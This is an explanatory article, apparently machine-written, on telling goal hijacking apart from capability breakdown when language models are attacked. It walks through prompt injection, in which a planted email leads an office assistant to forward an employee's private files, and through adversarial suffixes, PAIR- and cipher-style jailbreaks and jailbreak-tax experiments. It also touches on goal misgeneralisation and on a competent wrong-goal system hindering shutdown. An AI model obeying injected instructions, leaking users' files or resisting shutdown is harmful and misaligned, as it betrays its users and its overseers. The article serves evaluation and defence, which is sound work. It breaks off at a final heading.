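# Telling goal hijacking apart from capability breakdown in adversarial prompting

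## Two ways a hostile prompt can succeed

Adversarial prompting means writing input meant to make an artificial intelligence system do something its developers or users do not want. The target is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attack can succeed in two ways. In goal hijacking, the input makes the model competently pursue an aim other than the one its developer or user set. In capability breakdown, the input makes the model perform badly, so that it repeats itself, writes nonsense, never stops generating text or makes reasoning errors.

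An employee asks an office assistant built on a language model to summarise an email from a stranger, who has planted text in it meant for the assistant. The assistant may then find the employee's private files and forward them to the stranger, which is goal hijacking. It may instead repeat one phrase until it reaches its length limit, which is capability breakdown. Or it may try to forward the files but fail, for example by attaching an empty document, which has elements of both. In all three cases the employee gets no proper summary and may well report the same fault.

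### One stream of text

An email can steer the assistant because the model receives it in the same sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) as its instructions. The software joins the developer's system prompt (standing instructions that describe the job), the employee's request and the text of the email end to end. As David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the model only predicts the next token, with no internal distinction between data and instructions. Developers can mark which part is which and train a model to put their own instructions first. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

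*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares prompt attacks to two attacks on ordinary software. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a string of data so long that the computer ends up running part of it as commands. In SQL injection, an attacker slips code in among database entries. David C agrees that the attacks are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because a programmer can tell a database which part of a query is data, and the database will then never execute that part. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that has privileges and can be persuaded to use them by someone who has fewer. The office assistant fits this description well, since it can open the employee's files and the stranger can't.

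### Jailbreaks, injections and suffixes

A jailbreak is a prompt from the user that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained or told it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats it as a command. The planted text in the office example is a prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, calls this kind indirect. It also lists a direct kind, in which users themselves type instructions that compete with the developer's.

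People often mix up the terms "jailbreak" and "injection", as the programmer Simon Willison complained in a March 2024 post. Specialists don't all draw the line in the same place either. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes a jailbreak as a harmful request disguised as a harmless one, and an injection as user input disguised as a system-level instruction. This is a reasonable way to sort techniques but less useful for sorting consequences, since either disguise could lead to a competent model doing the wrong thing or to a model that no longer works.

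An adversarial suffix is a machine-optimised string, often meaningless to people, that an attacker adds to a prompt to change the model's output. The attacker picks a response, and a search program swaps tokens in the string, keeping the changes that make that response more likely. The search usually needs access to the model's internal numbers, though strings found on one model sometimes work on another.

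An unreadable prompt can make a model produce exactly the output an attacker chose. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked the chat model Llama 2 to repeat a row of digits, and it refused on the ground that the digits might be harmful. Given a long unreadable string instead, the same model produced those digits with a probability of 100%. In another test, the user asked for a translation of a "Chinese sentence" that no Chinese speaker could understand, and the model replied with a web address the researchers had chosen in advance. The same search method, with a different objective, also found strings that made the model write without stopping. Reading the prompt is therefore not enough to tell which kind of failure it will cause.

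### What counts as hijacking, and what counts as breakdown

The phrase "goal hijacking" originally had a narrow meaning in research on language models. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, used it for one of two attacks on GPT-3. The other was prompt leaking, which extracts the developer's hidden instructions. To test goal hijacking, they took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, for tasks such as correcting grammar, and gave each one a user input that told the model to ignore its task and print a particular sentence. They counted the attack as successful if the model printed that sentence.

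In the experiment by Perez and Ribeiro, goal hijacking worked 58.6% of the time on the newest version of GPT-3 they tried and 13.8% of the time on the weakest. The success rate was 70% with a harmless target sentence and 49.3% with a violent one. The results only partly support the conclusion, drawn in a summary of the work, that more capable models are more vulnerable. The conclusion is plausible, because a model has to be able to follow instructions before an attacker's instructions can do much with it, but success did not rise steadily with capability. The three versions in between scored 29.5%, 23.8% and 30.5%, in ascending order of capability. The experiment shows that an outsider could take control of the output, but printing one short sentence takes almost no skill, so it leaves open how much of the model's ability the attacker could also use.

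Later definitions cover whole tasks. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) defines hijacking as a malicious input causing a model to execute a different goal from the one in its system prompt. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to agents, which are language models that act over several steps through tools such as a browser or an email account. An attacker can hijack an agent through a poisoned database or a forged chat history as well as through the prompt. Neither definition requires the model to carry out the new goal well. The word "competently" adds that requirement. Without it, a model that fumbles the attacker's task would count the same as one that completes it.

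The closest established term for breakdown is NIST's "availability breakdown", which Vassilev and colleagues define as interference that disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to a system's outputs or functions. It only partly overlaps with capability breakdown, because it concerns access to the service rather than the model's capability. In some of their examples, injected instructions tell a chatbot that it may not use its search tool, make it replace letters with lookalikes so that later software calls fail, or make it begin every sentence with a marker that ends the text, so that the user receives a blank response. Each attack makes the service useless, as the attacker intended, but it is still a hijacking because the model follows the attacker's instructions.

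The looping assistant could therefore be a case of either goal hijacking or capability breakdown, since both would produce the same output. If the email contained a request to repeat a phrase forever and the assistant complied, its goal has changed but its ability is intact. If the email contained a string that disrupted the model while it was still trying to summarise, its capability has broken down.

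### The comparison with image classifiers

Older research on attacks against image classifiers distinguishes untargeted from targeted attacks. A classifier g takes an image x and returns a label, and the attacker adds a small change δ that a person wouldn't notice. In an untargeted attack, as Gan and colleagues define it, any wrong label will do: g(x + δ) ≠ o, where o is the original label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific label t: g(x + δ) = t. At first glance, breakdown resembles the untargeted attack and hijacking the targeted one.

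*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) offers a clean way to measure whether an attacker controls a model's answer or only makes it wrong. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, to work out a hidden linear rule from example pairs in the prompt and apply it to a final query. The attacker alters one or more pairs to force a chosen wrong answer. One score is the squared distance between the model's answer and the true one, and a second is the squared distance between the model's answer and the attacker's. A successful hijack makes the first distance large and the second close to zero, whereas an attack that only does damage would leave both large.

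A classifier that labels a cat "computer" because an attacker chose that label is still failing at its own task rather than doing another one well. The hijacked office assistant, by contrast, competently finds the right files, writes a covering note and sends everything to the right address. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) introduced the closest parallel in image research, in order to go beyond earlier attacks that had only degraded models or forced outputs fixed in advance. It showed that adding a single pattern to every input could make a classifier of everyday photographs do another job, such as reading handwritten digits or counting. The attack worked on six classifiers, and the attacker did not have to know the right answer for any given input because the model worked it out.

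*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) describes adversarial reprogramming as a composition of functions. The network already computes a function F, and the attacker wants a function G. The attacker looks for a mapping h_in from the new inputs to the old ones and a mapping h_out from the old outputs to the new ones, such that G ≈ h_out ∘ F ∘ h_in. Reprogramming succeeds when accuracy on the attacker's task is high, whereas an ordinary attack on a classifier succeeds when the error rate is high. This makes reprogramming much closer than an ordinary attack to goal hijacking in an agent.

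Anwar and colleagues use the terms "targeted" and "untargeted", which come from attacks on image models, differently. For them, a jailbreak resembles an untargeted attack because any unsafe answer counts as success, while hijacking resembles a targeted attack because only a specific output does. This puts a jailbroken model that writes a clear and accurate forbidden answer in the same "untargeted" category as a model that produces only noise. The distinction reflects how precisely the attacker specified the result, not how well the model still works. An untargeted attack also presupposes a correct label to move away from, but an email has many acceptable summaries.

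### Four outcomes for one email

It is better, then, to ask about the aim and the ability separately. For the office assistant that gives four outcomes.

| | Ability kept | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Aim kept | The assistant summarises the email. The attack has failed. | The assistant tries to summarise the email and loops on one phrase. This is capability breakdown. |
| Aim changed | The assistant forwards the private files. This is goal hijacking. | The assistant tries to forward the files and botches it. The aim is hijacked and the ability has broken down. |

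These categories are less clear-cut in practice. Vassilev and colleagues note that a hijacked agent may perform the attacker's task "instead of (or in addition to)" the user's. The employee could receive an excellent summary while the agent sends the files out in the background, and would have no reason to suspect anything. Breakdown can also go unnoticed, since some attacks corrupt a model's reasoning without changing its task. The employee then receives an incorrect summary that arrives on time and reads well.

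The botched forwarding is the hardest case to interpret. An ability can be lost only if it was there before, and an assistant that attaches an empty document may never have been good with attachments. If so, the hostile text changed its goal without damaging its abilities. An evaluator would need to know how well the assistant forwards the same files when the employee asks. They would also need some evidence that it was trying to forward the files at all, and inferring a goal from behaviour is itself difficult.

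A failed attack still deserves the operator's attention. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can be an early sign of one. A crash that looks like incompetence may come from an early version of an attack that later succeeds.

### Whose aim gives way

At least three parties have a stake in what the office assistant does: the developer who built it, the employee who uses it and the stranger who wrote the email. A jailbreak overrides the developer's limits on behalf of the user, who gets what they asked for. Any harm tends to fall on the developer or on people outside the conversation. An injection like the one in the email overrides the user on behalf of a third party, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that in many cases the user is the one harmed.

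The early experiments on GPT-3 fit neither description exactly. The user was the attacker, as in a jailbreak, but the attack diverted the application from its assigned job. Schneier mentions a similar real case, in which someone tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for a dollar. The chatbot followed the customer's wishes over the dealer's, and the customer didn't have to get past a ban on dangerous information.

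These differences affect how much an attacker loses if the model becomes less capable. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a difficult technical answer needs that answer to be right, so a jailbreak that also makes the model less capable partly fails. The stranger behind the email needs the assistant to handle files and addresses correctly but doesn't care about the quality of the summary. A vandal who only wants to disable the assistant is satisfied with breakdown. The categories can also combine. If an injected email contains a jailbreak, the stranger overrides both the developer and the employee.

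## How to tell a wrong goal from lost ability

The botched forwarding of the employee's files poses a problem that researchers also met in systems no attacker had touched. These systems had learned a task in one setting and failed at it in another, either because they had lost the skill or because they still had it and were using it for something else.

### Robustness in two dimensions

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) distinguishes how well a system's capabilities carry over to new conditions from how well its aim still matches the one its designers trained it for. A system whose capabilities don't carry over breaks down, while one that keeps its capabilities but not its aim competently pursues the wrong goal. Engineers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the drop in a system's score when conditions differ from those of its training. That quantity can't separate the two failures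 because both lead to low scores on the intended task.

On this view, more robustness isn't always better. Mikulik suggests that designers might sometimes prefer a totally confused system to one that competently pursues the wrong objective, since the competent one could hinder attempts to shut it down. Mikulik also concedes that neither axis has an obvious measure. A commenter, William_S, proposed measuring capability by inferring the goal from the system's behaviour in the new conditions, training a fresh system until it does equally well at that goal, and counting the training steps. The method works only if the goal is inferred correctly, which is the hard part.

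The two axes match the rows and columns of the earlier table of outcomes for the hostile email. But in Mikulik's cases, the model acquires the wrong aim in training, and it becomes apparent when conditions change. A hijacker writes the aim into the input, so an evaluator often has a specific aim to look for.

### The agent that ignored the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of a system keeping its skill while pursuing the wrong goal. The systems were reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect a reward. The paper defines goal misgeneralisation as occurring when an agent trained on a reward R earns little of it in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′. It contrasts this with a capability generalisation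 failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

The main example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels went for it far more reliably, so collecting it was not too hard for them.

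An agent that only runs right will still hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline implies, so the coin may still have influenced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins. In both cases, counting coins without the baseline would have overstated how much the agent was pursuing them.

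Goals other than "run right" could also explain the agent's behaviour. In training the coin stood next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to seek the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept going right in every one, which is evidence against the wall being its goal. Evaluators can use the same approach for prompt attacks. If two aims would produce the same behaviour, they can build a situation where the aims would lead to different actions.

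### The agent that got stuck

Shah and colleagues showed both kinds of failure in one agent, which was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. A partner bot that knew the order was often present during training, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They class this as a failure of capability. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although its inputs included the penalties. It scored well below zero, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

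Unlike Langosco and colleagues' definition, theirs counts a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could still have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. Suppose the hostile email leaves the office assistant able to forward files but no longer able to summarise anything. This would qualify under Langosco's definition, which requires only goal-directed behaviour and a low score on the intended task. It would not qualify under the stricter definition, because the assistant has also lost the ability to summarise.

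To apply the condition, an evaluator needs to know what a system could have done. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if someone can tune it to do the task well quickly, relative to teaching it from scratch. Tuning may mean rewording the prompt or training the model further on a small number of examples (fine-tuning). A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal, in their terms, if the model already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and the model need not represent a goal internally.

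Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about simple sums. Each sum had two unknown variables, and the computer in the dialogue asked for their values before answering. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 once told. Because the model could do the arithmetic, they interpreted this as a wrong goal, which was to ask at least one question before answering. Someone who saw only the question would probably have concluded that the model couldn't add.

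A wrong goal can look like lost ability. Shah and colleagues cite an image classifier for skin lesions that was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They describe it as competently pursuing the wrong goal of detecting rulers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) points out that such a system will also fail to predict malignancy on more varied images, which makes it a capability failure too. Both descriptions are accurate because they concern different tasks, detecting rulers and detecting malignancy. A claim that a model has kept or lost ability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task.

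### Why behaviour alone does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raised a more basic objection. They were considering how a machine might learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any system that may be bad at getting what it wants. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which records what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. Together these produce its policy π, the complete account of what it would do in every situation:

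p(R) = π

An observer sees the policy and tries to work back to the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the observed policy. The looping assistant might have the goal of summarising the email and a broken planner, or the goal of repeating a phrase and a perfect planner. Its main goal might even be to avoid repeating the phrase, with a planner that always picks the worst action. All three explanations fit the same output. Watching for longer won't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows the whole policy.

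Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate the planner and the reward. Some of the shortest explanations are useless, such as that the agent wants nothing and acts as it does regardless, or that it gets a reward for whatever it does. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the length of the program, so simplicity can't distinguish an aim from its exact opposite. Unlike the first theorem, these results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language. The further claim that a sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones is a conjecture with informal support, and the first theorem doesn't depend on it either.

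People still judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think a few such assumptions might be enough for a machine to make these judgments too, and they call their result "no reason for despair".

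People testing a language model can also reword the request or fine-tune the model briefly to see whether the missing skill returns. They can read the hostile text, where the attacker may state the aim outright. They can repeat the same attempt many times, since a consistent wrong result suggests an aim more strongly than scattered errors do. They can also look inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of an agent's behaviour in a grid world with attempts to decode its internal map and plans. This evidence will often be enough to tell a wrong goal from a lost ability.

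Re-prompting doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it only produces more behaviour, and the theorem already assumes the observer has seen all of it. Re-prompting can settle the question if the evaluator also assumes that a skill which returns after a small nudge was there all along. Shah and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of capability. It seems sensible, but how it applies depends on the test. If the assistant summarises well once the evaluator deletes the hostile text, it had the ability to begin with. To find out whether the ability survived the attack, the evaluator has to ask again with the text still in place. Fine-tuning needs more caution, because enough of it could teach the model a skill it never had.

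### The agent-or-device test

Langosco and colleagues also gave the distinction a formal test, which they took from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. The idea is to predict a system's moves in two ways and see which prediction does better. An "agent" model assumes that the system has a goal and usually takes the best available step towards it. A "device" model assumes that it reacts to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule, with occasional slips. Each model averages over many possibilities, whether goals or rules, and assigns a probability to the observed path τ. If the two models start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

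P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The scores below are negative log probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
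| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

Langosco and colleagues then applied the method to paths on a 20-by-20 grid. One set imitated an agent that kept going to a goal's old location after the goal had moved. The test gave these paths a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. Another set imitated a system that had memorised a single route and wandered at random when it started anywhere else. These paths got a probability of 0.0674. The researchers define goal misgeneralisation as a low reward together with a better score for the agent model, so the test separated the two failures correctly. However, they had scripted the paths to be clear examples of each failure, and they did not run the test on the CoinRun agent.

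Breakdown can take more than one form in such a test. A simple rule can easily predict a system that runs in circles, much as it could predict an assistant that repeats one phrase. Neither model predicts random movement well, and the device model scores only slightly better. Reporting both scores along with the verdict would be useful, because a small difference between two bad predictions is weak evidence.

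The result also depends on which goals the agent model includes. Orseau and colleagues included four goals, and running in circles was not among them. If an attacker had told the office assistant to repeat a phrase forever, a test that didn't include that goal could classify the obedient assistant as broken.

Attacks that take effect partway through a task create another difficulty. An assistant might begin a summary, reach the planted instruction and turn to the private files. In the last row of the table, the agent model scored well only because Orseau and colleagues allowed it to switch goals along the way. Without switching, its score rose to 92.1, worse than the device model's 64.5, so the test would have classified a purposeful system with two successive goals as a device. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switching. Their version suits a robot with one fixed goal, but it could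 misclassify a mid-task hijacking as a breakdown.

The full test would be hard to run on a modern language model. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a sensible list of goals with starting probabilities is hard, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. A simpler procedure is more practical for prompt attacks, because the attacker's goal is often known and the task has a recognisable beginning and end.

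### Three quantities to report

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, show how to take a model's ability into account when judging its pursuit of a goal. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

A value of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if these were modest, and 0 means it did no better than chance. To estimate what a model's abilities allowed, the researchers tested the parts of each task separately. In one task, a model had to take noisy measurements of several blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The researchers tested how accurately it could measure a single block, then simulated how good a tower it should be able to build. All the models took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was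 only a step in a larger task. Poor towers were therefore partly due to models not using an ability they had.

The equivalent check for an attack on an agent is to have a legitimate user ask for the same task. In an invented example, an attacker wants an agent to find a file and send it to an outside address. When a legitimate user asks for this, the agent starts every time and finishes 80 times in 100. Two attacks, A and B, then try to make the agent do the same thing without the user's consent.

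| Invented figures, 100 attempts each | Legitimate request | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the agent starts the task | 100 | 50 | 12 |
| Attempts in which it finishes | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Overall success | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Share finished, of those started | 80% | 20% | 83% |

Both attacks have an attack success rate of 10%, and a study that reported only this figure would rate them as equal. Yet A redirects the agent in half of all attempts and leaves it much worse at the task, while B rarely redirects it but leaves its ability intact. The success rate hides this difference because it is a product of two other quantities:

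success = engagement × completion given engagement

Engagement is the share of attempts in which the agent starts the attacker's task, and it measures how often the attack changes the agent's aim. Completion given engagement is the share of those attempts in which the agent finishes the task, and it measures how well the agent performs once redirected. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts in which the agent finishes the attacker's task. This is 0.50 × 0.20 for A and 0.12 × 0.83 for B, or about 0.10 for both.

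The second figure is hard to interpret without the unattacked baseline. If legitimate users also got a finished result only 20% of the time, attack A would have done no damage. The actual baseline is 80%, so the agent completes tasks at a quarter of its normal rate under attack A (0.20 / 0.80) and at its full normal rate under attack B. To settle the comparison, a study therefore has to report engagement, completion given engagement and the baseline.

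A version of attack A that redirected the agent just as often without impairing it would succeed 40% of the time (0.50 × 0.80) instead of 10%. Attack B can't improve this way because its agent already finishes the task at the normal rate. It could succeed more often only by getting the agent to start the task more often.

The definition of "starting" has to serve the same purpose as the passable wall in CoinRun, so it should cover only actions that serve the attacker's aim and not the user's. Opening the email proves nothing, because the assistant has to open it to write the summary. Searching for a private file that the summary doesn't need is much better evidence of a hijacked goal.

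An agent may begin the attacker's task, then recognise the instruction as hostile and stop, or go back to the user's request. Its completion rate falls although its ability is unharmed. In the example, the 40 unfinished attempts under attack A count as damage only if the agent kept trying and made mistakes, such as attaching the wrong file. Evaluators have to read the logs to find out. They should also keep the runs that never end. Everitt and colleagues excluded the occasional runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps. That suited their purpose, but in a study of attacks those runs may be the capability breakdowns.

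The sample for attack B is also small. Ten completions out of 12 are compatible with a true rate of about 55% to 95%, so B could be moderately reducing the agent's ability without this test detecting it. The estimate for A is more precise, at about 11% to 33%, which is well below the baseline. The 12 attempts in which B worked may also have involved unusually easy files, so the evaluator should compare them with legitimate requests for the same files. If the agent sometimes declines those requests too, the evaluator should split the baseline in the same way, into how often the agent starts and how often it finishes once it has started.

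These figures measure only the attacker's task. Under attack B, the agent did not start that task in 88 attempts, but the figures don't show whether it wrote 88 good summaries or looped on a phrase in half of them. To detect a breakdown there, the evaluator has to apply the same three measures to the user's task: how often the agent starts the summary when the hostile text is present, how often it then completes the summary properly, and how often it completes the summary properly when the email is harmless.

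## Experiments on whether jailbroken chatbots keep their abilities

In a jailbreak, the attacker is also the user, so an evaluator has only one task to score. The evaluator still has to measure engagement, completion and the baseline. Early jailbreak papers mostly reported only how often the model answered.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a jailbreak's reported success rate can be misleading. An earlier paper had reported that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and it quoted the start of an answer that looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full answers, most were vacuous or incoherent, and the ones about explosives contained nothing a reader could act on.

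They proposed a score that gives a refusal zero and rates any other answer on how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

To check the new score, researchers compared it with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On average, it was 0.01 higher than the human ratings, while a program that only searched for refusal phrases rated the answers 0.48 higher.

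A low score can still mean that the model was either unwilling or unable to answer well, so Souly and colleagues ran two further tests that removed unwillingness as an explanation. In one, they sent jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model that has no safety training and answers forbidden questions even without a jailbreak. In the other, they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions wrapped in the same jailbreaks. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers.

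A convincing answer can also be wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is relevant, factually correct and complete enough to use, with any steps in a workable order. This is a better test of danger, but it again combines the model's willingness to answer and its ability to answer well in a single score.

### Models that refuse school maths

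In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured directly whether jailbroken models answer correctly. This is difficult with harmful requests, because it takes an expert to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and outside researchers rarely have a copy of the model without its safety training for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing questions that have known answers and that models normally answer, and making the models refuse them. They could then jailbreak a model and check its answers against the known ones.

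The experiments used 1,000 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, harder competition problems from MATH, and 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP. The simplest way to produce refusals was a system prompt telling the model not to answer questions on the topic. With this prompt, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 99.6% of the grade-school problems, the 8-billion version 69.5%, and the 405-billion version 78.3%. After fine-tuning on examples of refusals, the two smaller models refused about 95%.

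These refusals were artificial, so the researchers also used the safety training a commercial model already had. They used GPT-4o to rewrite school problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, with the same numbers and logic. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, refused 92.8% of the resulting set, which they called EvilMath. Strange wording might itself make a problem harder, so they made a matching set, UnicornMath, about harmless oddities such as mythical creatures and magic potions. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the model could solve its unicorn version, and used the unicorn answers as the baseline.

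The jailbreak tax is the fraction of a model's normal accuracy that is lost when it answers under a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

The 70-billion Llama solved 93.9% of the school problems before the researchers made it refuse them. The most damaging attack was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target answers. Its reported tax on these problems was 91%, which implies that the jailbroken model got only about 8.5% of its answers right:

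(93.9 − 8.5) / 93.9 ≈ 0.91

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so a refusal lowers the attack's success rate but doesn't change the tax. In the earlier example of attacks on an agent, the success rate corresponds to engagement, and jailbroken accuracy corresponds to completion given engagement. Attack A in that example cut completion from 80% to 20%, so it would have a tax of 75%.

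### Expensive and cheap attacks

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight attacks and found that the loss of accuracy varied greatly between them. PAIR caused the largest loss (the maximum given in their abstract is 92%). TAP, a related method that explores several lines of rewriting, also caused a large loss on school maths. But adding a line to the system prompt that told the model to answer after all did not reduce accuracy in either maths or biology. Fine-tuning the refusals away reduced accuracy only slightly, as did many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with up to 200 example exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions.

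Some attacks restored the model's full maths score, which would have been impossible if learning to refuse had damaged its maths ability. The losses under PAIR must therefore come from the attack. The researchers also tested the refusing models on unrelated subjects and found no significant change in performance.

An attack's success rate did not reliably predict its tax. TAP and GCG, which adds an adversarial suffix, succeeded about equally often on the school problems but had very different taxes. Many-shot jailbreaking preserved accuracy in biology but got answers to fewer than 20% of the questions. Souly and colleagues found a relationship between overcoming refusals and losing ability, but they compared 37 jailbreaks, and a moderate trend could easily go undetected in a set of eight.

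PAIR was also one of the two most effective methods in the StrongREJECT tests. This may be partly because StrongREJECT doesn't check answers against a key, and a confident wrong solution can be as specific and convincing as a right one. The tasks also differ. A general request for advice can keep its meaning when loosely reworded, but an arithmetic problem changes if the rewriter drops one number.

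PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer EvilMath questions more than 99% of the time. The largest loss from any attack was 26%, which is substantial but much less than Llama's worst loss, and it occurred in a model with real safety training.

Harder problems did not always lead to larger losses. On the hardest MATH problems, PAIR removed over 80% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy. TAP removed over 40%, as did MultiJail, which translates the question into another language. Yet PAIR and TAP caused their largest losses on the grade-school set.

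Larger models did not reduce the tax either. For most attacks, it was similarly high on the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama. On biology questions, the attacks that worked most often on the largest model even tended to have a slightly higher tax on it.

### Smaller losses in stronger Claude models

About a year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that stronger models did lose less ability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They tested Opus 4.6 again with its "thinking", the reasoning it writes before answering, at maximum effort. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had tried to break deployed safeguards, some through Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Nineteen disguise text with a cipher, such as Morse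 code, and the rest use methods such as roleplay, injected text and adversarial strings.

Zhu and colleagues tested the models on five multiple-choice tests in biology and related science, including GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and CloningScenarios, which has long problems about planning DNA cloning. They asked each question in ten ways, such as by telling the model to reason at length or to decode the text first. For each combination of model, test and jailbreak, they kept the best of the ten scores, reasoning that a real attacker would also look for the best wording. They did the same for the baseline.

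The table gives percentage accuracy on two of the five tests and the average relative loss across all five. Zhu and colleagues report the first and last averages, and the others follow from their accuracy figures.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, normal | GPQA Diamond, jailbroken | Cloning-Scenarios, normal | Cloning-Scenarios, jailbroken | Average loss, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 | 39.1 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 33.1% |
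| Sonnet 4 | 70.2 | 51.4 | 63.6 | 44.7 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 48.4 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 75.8 | 62.7 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9 | 70.9 | 75.8 | 62.7 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4 | 87.3 | 97.0 | 73.2 | 7.7% |

Most of the 7.7% loss comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four tests, the strongest configuration lost about 3.5% on average, and on one it lost nothing. The CloningScenarios result is also less reliable than the others. The baseline scores on that test are all multiples of one thirty-third, which suggests that it has only 33 questions and that 97.0% means 32 correct answers. Taking the best of ten scores on such a short test probably somewhat inflates both the baseline and the apparent loss.

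The same test shows why relative loss can be a poor measure of danger. Maximum thinking increased Opus 4.6's loss on CloningScenarios from about 17% to 25%, even though its jailbroken score rose from 62.7% to 73.2%, because its normal score rose more. An attacker would care about the jailbroken score. On all five tests, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 did with no jailbreak.

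### Reading the question and reasoning about it

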